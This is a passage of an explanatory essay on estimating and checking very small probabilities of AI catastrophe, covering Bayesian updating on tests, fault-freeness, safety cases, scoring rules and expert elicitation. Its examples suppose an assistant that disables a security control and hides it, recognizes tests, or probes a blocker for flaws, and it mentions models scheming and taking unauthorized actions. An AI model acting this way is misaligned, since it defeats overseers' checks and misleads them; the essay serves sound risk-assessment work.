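The choice of surrogate changed the results as much as the choice of model did. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B gave a very long response 54.5% of the time with prompts built from its own vocabulary, but only 0.93% of the time with prompts from Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that their probabilities should be read as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The probabilities are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, and an assessor could also use them to check whether a change to a model has made an event rarer.

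RARETRAP also depends on a scale of severity. It can approach a 20,000-token response through shorter ones, such as a response of 8,000 tokens. The behavior in claim (b) has no built-in scale, because the assistant either switches off the security control and hides having done so or does not. The assessors would have to invent intermediate steps, such as mentioning the control, looking up how to disable it and drafting the command. If the assistant sometimes disabled the control without going through those steps, the method could search in the wrong direction and miss the event.

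### From a chance to a forecast

A per-prompt chance becomes a forecast only when someone combines it with a distribution of prompts. The misbehavior rate per prompt is an average of the per-prompt chances, weighted by how often each prompt occurs:

rate = Σ (share of uses with prompt x) × (per-prompt chance for x)

If a million people sent Llama-3.1-8B the original wording of the request about xenophobic attitudes, we would expect 0.13 harmful responses. If 1 in 1,000 of them used the riskiest paraphrase instead, we would expect about 280. The model's propensities are the same in both forecasts, so studying the model can't show which forecast is right. We also need to know how often people use each wording, which has to come from records of use, like the conversations in OpenAI's deployment simulation, or from an assumption about future users.

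A developer has both the weights and the records, so it could apply importance sampling to a random sample of real prompts. Angell and colleagues suggest something close to this as future work. How much it would help depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. If every prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing misbehavior, estimates for a few hundred prompts would be enough to find the overall rate. If instead 1 prompt in 10,000 always produces misbehavior and the others never do, the overall rate is the same, but a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous ones. The developer would then estimate a rate of zero, however precisely it had measured the chance for each prompt in the sample.

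## Forming a degree of belief that the model is unsafe

Claim (c) is about dangers that this kind of sampling can miss. The assessor's credence that the assistant has a hidden disposition leading to catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. The assistant either has such a disposition or doesn't, so the figure measures the assessor's uncertainty.

One can still connect the figure to a frequency through the process that produced the model. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, do this for ordinary software. They treat a program as a random draw from all the programs its developers' methods might have produced, and ask what share of those contain a flaw. For the assistant, the class would be all the models the same training process might have produced from different random starting weights. An assessor who knew that 1 in 10,000 of them had the disposition,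 and knew nothing else about this one, should have a credence of 1 in 10,000. But nobody has trained 10,000 versions to measure that share, and the assessor does know other things about this model, such as its test results.

### What a clean test is worth

Call the model "flawed" if it has the disposition and "sound" if it does not. Bayes' theorem is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

odds of flawed after the result = odds of flawed before × P(result | flawed) / P(result | sound)

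An assessor who starts with a 1% credence that the model is flawed has odds of 1 to 99. A credence of 1 in 10,000 is odds of 1 to 9,999. To get from the first to the second, the assessor needs evidence that is 101 times (9,999/99) as likely if the model is sound as if it is flawed.

Ordinary tests fall far short of that. Suppose a sound model always passes a certain test suite, and a flawed one passes 90% of the time because the suite rarely creates the triggering conditions or because the model recognizes tests. After a pass, the credence is

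(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.9%

The suite may have taken months to build, and it has lowered the credence by a tenth of a percentage point.

The starting credence matters as much as the test. If sound models always pass, the requirements are:

| Credence before the test | Ratio needed to reach 1 in 10,000 | Largest share of flawed models that may pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,999 | 0.01% |
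| 10% | 1,111 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 101 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% |

Coherence alone won't tell the assessor which row to start from.

A failed test can be much more informative than a passed one. If flawed models fail 1 time in 10 and sound ones fail 1 time in 1,000, a single failure raises the credence that the model is flawed from 1% to about 50%.

### Why a similar test adds little

If every new suite had an independent 90% chance of passing a flawed model, 44 clean suites would be enough to lower the credence from 1% to 1 in 10,000. That independence is implausible, because a flawed model that passes the first suite probably has a disposition that suites of that type don't trigger. In the extreme case, such suites always expose one flawed model in ten and never expose the other nine. The first clean result then lowers the credence to 0.9%, and the next 43 don't change it.

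Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a formula for the value of a second piece of evidence. With C for the claim that the model is sound, and E1 and E2 for the two results, it is

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The left side is the factor by which the second result raises confidence in the claim. It is largest when the second result would be surprising given only the first, but expected if the claim is true. Nobody who has seen one clean suite is surprised by a clean result from a near copy, so both probabilities on the right are close to 1 and confidence barely moves. (The formula is a poor guide to small doubts, though. Someone who is already 99.1% confident can't multiply that confidence by more than 1.009, even with evidence that cuts the remaining doubt a hundredfold. The ratio in the odds formula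 shows the difference better.)

The assessor needs a result that a flawed model would rarely produce. Suppose the company follows the first suite with a different sort of audit, perhaps of the model's internal computations, and that only 1% of the flawed models that passed the suite would also pass the audit. Passing the audit would then lower the credence from 0.9% to about 1 in 11,000.

The 1% is hard to justify. The company could train test models with deliberately planted dispositions and count how many the auditors find. The zero-failure bound implies that the auditors would have to find all of about 300 planted dispositions to show with 95% confidence that they miss at most 1%. Even then, planted dispositions may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves in training, which is the reference class problem again.

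Evidence from development, which Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to include, can also help because it affects the assessor's credence before any test. If a change to training justified starting at 0.1% instead of 1%, the tests would need a ratio of only 10.

### The probability of perfection

Engineers faced a version of this problem in the early 1990s, when they assessed the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The plant has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults. The secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". A perfect system, in their sense, will never fail in the critical way, however long it runs, though it may still violate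 requirements unrelated to safety.

The probability of perfection is separate from the failure rate. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the relation in a form equivalent to this one, where f is the credence that a flaw exists and q is the chance of failure per use if it does:

P(failure in one use) = f × q

P(no failure in n uses) = (1 − f) + f × (1 − q)^n

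The term 1 − f does not shrink as n grows. If f is 1 in 10,000, the assessor can be at least 99.99% confident that the assistant will get through its 730 million conversations, or any larger number, without a catastrophe. To get that confidence from a failure rate alone, the company would have to demonstrate a rate below 1 in 7.3 trillion conversations, which no feasible test could do.

Separating f from q also shows that the probability of catastrophe in a single conversation may be a poor guide to the risk over a whole deployment. Suppose f, the probability that the assistant is flawed, is 1%. If a flawed assistant would cause a catastrophe in 1 conversation in 100 (q), the probability for the next conversation is 1 in 10,000. If q is instead 1 in a billion, that probability is 1 in 100 billion, which is ten million times lower. But the probabilities of at least one catastrophe over the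 whole deployment are 1% and 0.52%, respectively.

Littlewood and Rushby derive a bound for a system with two protections, one of them simple enough that it may be perfect. The probability that both fail is at most the failure rate of the other protection multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. They assume the worst case, that the simple protection, if imperfect, fails every time it is needed. One can't normally multiply the failure rates of two complex systems, because the same difficult cases may defeat both. Suppose the assistant tries to switch off the security control in 1 conversation in 10,000, and a small program blocks the command. With a credence of 1% that the blocker has a flaw, the bound is 1 in a million conversations.

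Littlewood and Rushby add a term for doubts that affect both systems, such as a shared misunderstanding of what safety requires, and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value. That raises the total to 1.1 in 100,000, nearly all of which comes from the shared doubt.

The bound also assumes that a flaw in the backup doesn't make the main system more likely to fail. This is reasonable for a reactor's protection software, but an AI model might look for a flaw in the blocker and act only after finding one. The probability of a successful attempt could then be as high as the probability of an attempt, 1 in 10,000.

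"Possibly perfect" is also hard to apply to the assistant itself. Littlewood and Rushby reserve the idea for very simple systems, where the evidence would include a formal specification and a proof that the software meets it. A large language model is very complex, and nobody has a formal specification of "will not contribute to a catastrophe". An assessor may still hold a credence that the model lacks one particular disposition, but the evidence for this will be weaker than the evidence that a hard-wired shutdown system is perfect.

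### Conservative Bayesian inference

To learn from a clean record, the assessor needs beliefs about q as well as f, but few people could defend a full distribution for the failure rate of a flaw nobody has seen. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) avoids this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only f, and the method uses whichever prior distribution consistent with f gives the worst prediction.

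Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst prior puts all the doubt on a single value of q. After k clean conversations, the probability of at least one failure in the next m is then

f × [(1 − q)^k − (1 − q)^(k + m)] / [(1 − f) + f × (1 − q)^k]

If q were large, the clean record would almost rule the flaw out. If q were tiny, the flaw would be unlikely to matter soon. The worst value lies in between. With f at 1%, 30,000 clean conversations behind the assistant and 30,000 ahead, it is about 1 in 43,000. The predictions for longer periods are less reassuring:

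| Conversations ahead, after 30,000 clean ones | Worst-case probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.012% |
| 30,000 | 0.25% |
| 1 million (one day) | 0.87% |
| 730 million (two years) | 1.0% |

Over the whole deployment, the test barely changes the prediction, which stays close to the 1% that the assessor started with. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, the company would need to have already seen about 37 times as many clean conversations as the model has left to handle. For two years of service, that is 27 billion conversations, which would take 73 years at a million a day. An assessor who started with f at 1 in 10,000 would meet the target without any test. The claim about the deployment therefore depends almost entirely on the justification for the starting value of f.

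Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, write that someone with 95% prior confidence that a system has no critical faults, who then sees n hours without failure, can expect about 10 × n more failure-free hours. By Strigini and Povyakalo's formula, the guaranteed probability that those further hours will be failure-free is only about 96%, up from 95% before any testing.

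A prior that looks pessimistic can also give an optimistic result. Suppose the assessor assumes that, if the assistant is flawed, every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A flawed assistant would then fail in half of its conversations on average and would almost never get through 30,000 of them without failing, so a clean record lowers the credence in a flaw from 1% to about 1 in 3 million. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the assumption about q. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) stresses that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim and a particular set of observations.

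By their calculations, an assessor who considers all failure rates equally likely needs to see software handle 4,602 demands without failure to be about 99% confident that it will handle the next 46. A more cautious assessor, who specifies only how much probability that prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rate, needs to see it handle 46,861.

Failures are a bigger problem. If the assessor has asserted nothing but f, one confirmed failure proves that a flaw exists, and the worst remaining possibility is that the system nearly always fails. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because engineers do discard the old argument when a supposedly faultless product fails, and either fix the product or find a new argument for it. An assessor who has made finer assertions about q, as in Salako and Muhammad's example, can recover from a failure with more testing.

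Rushby and colleagues think this reasoning explains how regulators can sensibly approve aircraft. A new type may have made only about 1,000 test flights when it enters service, though the whole fleet may eventually make a billion flights. At first, regulators only need enough confidence to cover six months of flights by a small fleet. If those go well, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

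An AI company could release a model in stages for the same reason. If each stage doubled the total number of conversations, the worst-case probability of failure in each stage would be 0.25%, given no failures in the earlier stages. This works less well for AI models than for aircraft, because developers often replace a model within months and the old model's record doesn't carry over to the new one. The formula also assumes independent trials with a constant failure rate. A disposition to misbehave only after access widens would violate that assumption, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

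### Assurance 2.0 and the seven-day claim

A safety case usually rests on many claims, and the assessor may be unsure of each one. Barrett and colleagues tried to put a probability on the top claim of a case about cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby that has three stages before any arithmetic:

1. The developers build a positive case. They break the top claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each of the lowest claims directly, and they write out the assumptions (called side claims) that make each step logically valid.
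2. Other people search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it attacks and every claim above it count as unsupported.
3. The developers list the minor doubts that remain and decide whether the risk from them is acceptable.

The assessor waits until this point to assign a probability to each of the lowest claims and side claims, then combines the probabilities. The product method multiplies them, which assumes that the claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1, which gives a lower bound even if the claims are dependent.

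Barrett and colleagues use a small part of a hypothetical case as their example. It claims that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day (probability 0.6), staff revise the safety case within five days (0.9), and the developer takes the system offline within one more day (0.8). With the four side claims included, the product method gives an overall confidence of 0.2. The other method subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1. Here the doubts add up to more than 1, so the result is negative, and Barrett and colleagues round it up to 0.

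The inputs were only illustrative, but any argument of this kind can be worked backward from the overall confidence required to the confidence each part needs. For 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, each of the seven parts needs a probability of about 99.3%. For a total doubt of only 1 in 10,000, each part could contribute about 1 in 70,000. If the argument had a hundred parts, each could contribute 1 in a million.

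To obtain probabilities less arbitrarily, Barrett and colleagues experimented with a panel of AI models in place of human experts. Fifty copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 expert roles, gave estimates in up to five rounds and saw a summary of the answers between rounds. The panel gave a probability of 67% to the doubt that developers have incentives not to shut a system down, and 19% to the doubt that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Ten repeated runs gave similar figures. Repeatability is useful, but fifty copies of one model share its mistakes, so their agreement adds about as little as a repeated test suite. (Whether anyone can check such estimates against outcomes is a separate question.)

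Barrett and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. The parts of a case are rarely independent, since several may depend on the same team and budget. A more thorough case tends to get a lower score, because every added claim brings some doubt. Assessors can adjust the numbers by hand to compensate, but that makes the result more subjective. New types of attack are also hard to assess in advance.

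Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument. If a probability matters to the decision, they prefer to state it in the claim itself, as in "at most 1 conversation in 10,000", and argue for it there. Their later paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, presents a method that allows for different degrees of dependence between claims. Practitioners remain skeptical of such numbers in general. Of the 19 whom researchers interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

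A confidence of 0.2 in the seven-day claim does not mean an 80% chance of disaster, because the company might take only eight days, or no attack might come. The assessor still has to estimate how likely harm is if the argument fails.

### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a tiny risk has really calculated the risk on the condition that the argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

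P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the company's safety case yields a risk of 1 in 10,000 if it is sound. The assessor gives it a 1% chance of being unsound and thinks that the risk would then be 5%. The total is

0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000599

or about 6 in 10,000. More than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so a more precise calculation within the argument would hardly help. The correction matters less for larger estimates. If the safety case had yielded 10%, the same doubts would have left the total at almost exactly 10%.

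A 1% chance of a serious error is a plausible assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. Errors can also lie in the theory or model behind a calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

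Their main example is from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists estimated the risk that it would convert the Earth into "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong, which is over a million times the estimated risk. The argument did contain an error. It relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years.

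When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the flawed argument about accelerators, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound, may be very small. This is harder to assume for AI models. A collider disaster requires physics that nobody has observed, whereas Anthropic has documented models taking unauthorized actions on real systems, though none of those cases was a catastrophe.

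A second argument helps if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000. If the 5% risk applies only when both fail, the total risk drops from 6 in 10,000 to about 1.05 in 10,000. Physicists took a similar approach to the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. They also argued that stable black holes would probably keep an electric charge, in which case similar ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. Their third argument was that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed certain stars. A second argument helps a company much less if both of its arguments assume that the model can't recognize tests.

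### Whether the added numbers are only guesses

The obvious objection is that the assessor made up the 1% and the 5%. Different guesses give very different totals, shown here per 10,000:

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Risk if unsound: 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 21 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 11 | 51 | 201 |

The objection is correct that "6 in 10,000" is imprecise, but that is not a reason for the company to go back to 1 in 10,000. Leaving out the second term means guessing that it is zero, the one value nobody could defend. The total stays below 2 in 10,000 only if the two guessed numbers multiply to less than about 1 in 10,000, and a company that reports the lower figure should have to explain why it thinks they do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, makes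 the general point that people have to work with rough and contested probabilities from experts when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options.

Uncertainty about the guesses doesn't cancel out either. An assessor who finds 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible as the chance that the argument is unsound should use their average, 3.7%. If the risk is 5% when the argument is unsound, the total risk is about 19 in 10,000, and most of that comes from the 10% guess.

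Ord and colleagues accept that their argument might be wrong and show that this changes less than one might think. Someone who gives a 90% chance to the company's original figure of 1 in 10,000 being the right one to use, and 10% to the corrected figure of 6 in 10,000, gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6, or 1.5 in 10,000.

Applying the correction twice is also a mistake. Claim (c) is a credence, and a careful assessor will already have allowed for errors in the reasoning behind it, so adding another 5 in 10,000 would count the same doubt twice. Before correcting a company's "1 in 10,000", a reader has to find out whether it is the output of the safety argument or the assessor's credence after allowing for errors in that argument.

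## Checking a degree of belief about a rare event

If the figure is the assessor's degree of belief, the reader still has to decide how far to trust the assessor, and the deployment itself won't help much. Suppose a colleague puts the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the two years of service then pass safely. The assessor gave that outcome a 99.99% chance and the colleague gave it 99.9%, so the evidence favors the assessor by only 1.0009 to 1. A catastrophe would favor the colleague by 10 to 1, but it would come too late to be useful as evidence. A safe deployment is better evidence against very large errors. It would favor the assessor by about 2 to 1 over someone who had put the probability of catastrophe at 50%.

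Readers can instead check whether the assessor's credences fit together, and how well the assessor has done on other forecasts.

### Coherence and calibration

Coherence is the easiest thing to check because it doesn't require any outcomes. An assessor's credence in a catastrophe within two years should be at least as high as their credence in one within a year, and it should be the same whether the question asks for a percentage or for odds. People often fail the second test. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022 and also surveyed the public. In the discussion below the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader points out that asking the public for odds instead of percentages made their estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. The sample probabilities shown with the question may explain part of the gap.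 An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, and expected it to be smaller among experts.

Coherent credences can still be far from the truth, so the second check is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking calibration at 1 in 10,000 takes a very long record. If an assessor has made 1,000 independent forecasts at that level and none of the events happened, the zero-failure bound shows only that such events happen at a rate below 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the stated probability. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because someone who gives every new model the industry's average incident rate may be perfectly calibrated yet unable to tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

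### The logarithmic score

A scoring rule grades each forecast against what happened, and over many forecasts it rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. For a forecaster who gives an event probability p, the logarithmic score is

ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) if it does not

Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. A forecaster with a credence of q who reports p has an expected score of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest when p equals q. A penalty equal to the distance between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1) would not be proper, because someone with a credence of 1 in 10,000 would do best to report zero.

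The other common proper rule, the Brier score, squares that distance and penalizes false certainty less. *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (2017) gives the example of an event with a 1 in 10 chance each day, which one forecaster always puts at 0 and another at 1 in 4. Over 100 days with 10 events, the squared errors add up to 10 for the first forecaster and 11.25 for the second, so the forecaster who always called the event impossible gets the better score. Under the logarithmic score, that forecaster's penalty is infinite the first time the event happens. The logarithmic score therefore seems the better choice for risks where the worst mistake is to say "never".

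It also shows how much evidence we would need to tell the assessor from the colleague. Each time an event fails to happen, the assessor gains ln(0.9999/0.999), or about 0.0009, on the colleague. Each time one does happen, the colleague gains ln 10, or about 2.3. The running difference between their scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio (the probability that one forecaster gave to the whole record, divided by the probability that the other gave it). For a ratio of 20 to 1, the difference has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the colleague's average gain per forecast is

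0.001 × 2.3026 − 0.999 × 0.0009005 = 0.001403

and dividing 2.9957 by this gives about 2,100 forecasts. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the assessor gains only 0.00067 per forecast on average and needs about 4,500. The same calculation for larger probabilities gives much smaller numbers:

| Rival forecasts | Forecasts needed if the higher is right | Forecasts needed if the lower is right |
|---|---|---|
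| 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 | 21 | 42 |
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 | 210 | 440 |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 | 2,100 | 4,500 |

The forecasts have to concern independent events, and someone has to check whether each one happened. An assessor who judged one new model a month would need 175 years to make 2,100 forecasts. These figures are also averages, so a particular record can mislead by chance. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, there is a 12% chance that none of the 2,100 events happens, and the record would then favor the wrong forecaster by more than 6 to 1.

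The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they judge, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same but never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the first would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score than the second, and a trillion for a better Brier score.

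Much of that difficulty arises because the two forecasters judge different events, which makes most of the difference between their scores noise. They would also disagree about only 1 event in 100. If both judged the same events, the comparison would need about 100,000 forecasts, by a rough calculation. If every event also had a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. Overestimation is therefore detectable in principle, but no one has a thousand resolved forecasts about rare disasters caused by AI.

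Scoring has a similar weakness when a forecast covers a range of severities, as when a hydrologist gives a probability for every possible flood height. According to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one that is wrong about the extremes. The paper proposes a separate calibration test for extreme outcomes. But grading forecasters only on the extreme events that happened encourages them to exaggerate, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows. After a catastrophe, someone who had said 50% looks wiser than someone who had said 1 in 10,000, even if 1 in 10,000 was the better forecast on the evidence available.

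### Precursors, steps and second opinions

An easier test, based on the first row of the table, is to publish forecasts of precursors, which are less serious and more frequent events that would probably come before a catastrophe. For example, the assessor can forecast whether outside testers will get the assistant to disable a control within three months, or whether the next internal audit will find that it has exceeded its permissions. A few dozen such forecasts can reveal a tenfold error if the probabilities are between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100.

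This check assumes that someone who forecasts precursors well also knows how often they lead to something worse. The assessor's 1 in 10,000 might combine a 1 in 100 chance of a serious security incident with a 1 in 100 chance that the incident grows into a catastrophe. A record of incidents tests only the first estimate, and even that record may be poor. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that the field has no catastrophes against which to test its models and has documented possible near misses poorly. Workshop participants suggested copying NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which gathers safety reports because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators.

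Another partial check is to split the catastrophe into steps and test each one. If it requires four steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance given the steps before it, the total is 1 in 10,000, and a few dozen trials per step would reveal a large error. However, it is hard to test a step under the condition that the earlier ones have succeeded. A model that has evaded one safeguard is probably more capable than average, and so more likely to evade the next. If the first step has a 1 in 10 chance and each later one has a 1 in 2 chance once the earlier steps have succeeded, the total is 1 in 80. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models assume independent parameters, although a model's abilities tend to rise together. Modeling the dependence explicitly takes a lot of work, because even ten parameters have 45 pairs. Splitting also misses any route to catastrophe that nobody listed,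 which is why the workshop's participants thought that many such risk models may give only a lower bound on the total risk.

A company can also ask several assessors to work separately, then compare their answers. Agreement adds little if the assessors relied on the same evidence, as with similar test suites, but disagreement is useful if the company can trace it to a particular assumption. In the institute's tournament, domain experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median domain expert still put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

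The institute also measured how well participants predicted one another's forecasts, and those who did it best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. Rewarding such predictions is a way to score forecasts that will take decades to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it has worked about as well as ordinary scoring on some questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. The method relies on two assumptions, that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that the truth is the best guide to what the others will say. The second assumption fails once there is a well-known estimate that everyone can copy.

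### How well people judge very small probabilities

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low (80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years.

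A study by Barbara Mellers, Jeffrey Friedman and others found that geopolitical forecasts became less accurate when the researchers replaced exact numbers with verbal phrases or a few broad categories. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precise numbers helped especially with very rare events such as mass atrocities. This is a reason to prefer a number to "very low". But even mass atrocities probably happen in far more than 1 in 10,000 of the cases forecast, so the finding doesn't show that anyone can tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

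### How AI risk models elicit and combine estimates

Some researchers have begun to collect such judgments systematically. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks by people who use AI. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. They divided an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' tactics, and estimated the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did.

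Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to give estimates for one model, about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They imagined an AI system that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty, and estimated how much it would help an attacker. With ten risk factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had 50 quantities to estimate. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

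The researchers turned each expert's answers into probability distributions and drew thousands of random samples. Each sample used only one expert's estimates, which affects the result. For example, if one expert gives each step of a three-step attack a 50% chance and another gives each step 10%, their overall estimates are 12.5% and 0.1%, which average 6.3%. Averaging their answers step by step would instead give 30% for each step and 2.7% overall, which matches neither expert's view and hides how far apart they are.

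Some of the answers failed simple checks. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should usually report more uncertainty, but the correlation between distance and uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine experts. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Some of its estimates were also incoherent, which a reader can find without waiting for an attack. It sometimes predicted less help from an AI system that could solve harder problems, although the instructions stated that the system could solve all the easier ones too.

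The nine experts' task took weeks or months, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Critics object that experts may judge the final outcome better than the steps. An expert estimating next year's total damage can allow for defenders responding to losses and more criminals taking up a profitable method, while a fixed multiplication leaves these out. Supporters reply that narrow questions are easier to think about, and that experts answering one broad question may have different scenarios in mind. But if experts agree on every step and still disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model connecting the two, which the organizers chose. It is probably sensible to ask for both kinds of estimate and investigate any large gap between them.

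Claim (c) is harder to check. Hackers have attacked companies for decades, so the steps of an attack are known and baseline statistics exist. But Jackson and colleagues point out that no catalog like MITRE ATT&CK exists for loss of control over an AI system. They also see using AI models as the experts as circular, because the estimates then come from the same kind of system whose risk is in question.

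### Whether policy can rest on such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by induction from similar past cases or by deduction from a reliable theory. Both methods work for large asteroid impacts, because there have been thousands of small ones and the physics is known. They argue that neither works for extinction by AI, because nothing like it has happened and nobody has a theory that predicts it. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which varies widely. In the institute's tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and a forecaster's belief alone is not enough.

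They also suspect that the estimates are too high, for two reasons. People who think AI is very powerful are more likely to work on it, and the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so heavily that an unsure forecaster does best to report the upper end of their range. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because an estimate can be near the upper end without being exaggerated. If you think the chance is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, your credence should be the average, about 1 in 200.

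One reply is that institutions already act on subjective probabilities of events that can't be repeated. A company can go bankrupt only once, yet investors' guesses about whether it will do so affect its share price, which other people use to make decisions. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, note that a common answer to objections like von Mises's about single cases is that every event is unique in some way.

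The comparison with investors is limited. Investors can learn which kinds of judgment are reliable because thousands of companies have failed, and they lose their own money when they judge badly. Regulators have no comparable record of AI catastrophes to learn from, and their bad estimates harm other people. Still, a regulator who refuses to state a probability makes a decision that depends on one. If approving a model would bring benefits worth $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, approval makes sense only if the added risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000.

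Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, favor interpreting experts' probabilities as degrees of belief. They think numbers make it easier to compare scenarios and see where a safeguard would help most, but warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially numbers that look precise.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against using an unsupported probability to justify a burdensome rule. They don't object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions. A degree of belief about one model can draw on test results and incidents, which a forecast of extinction by 2100 mostly can't. Their argument also applies to reassuring numbers, so if a 10% chance of extinction has no adequate basis, a developer's unexplained 1 in 10,000 doesn't either.

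### Ranges, belief and plausibility

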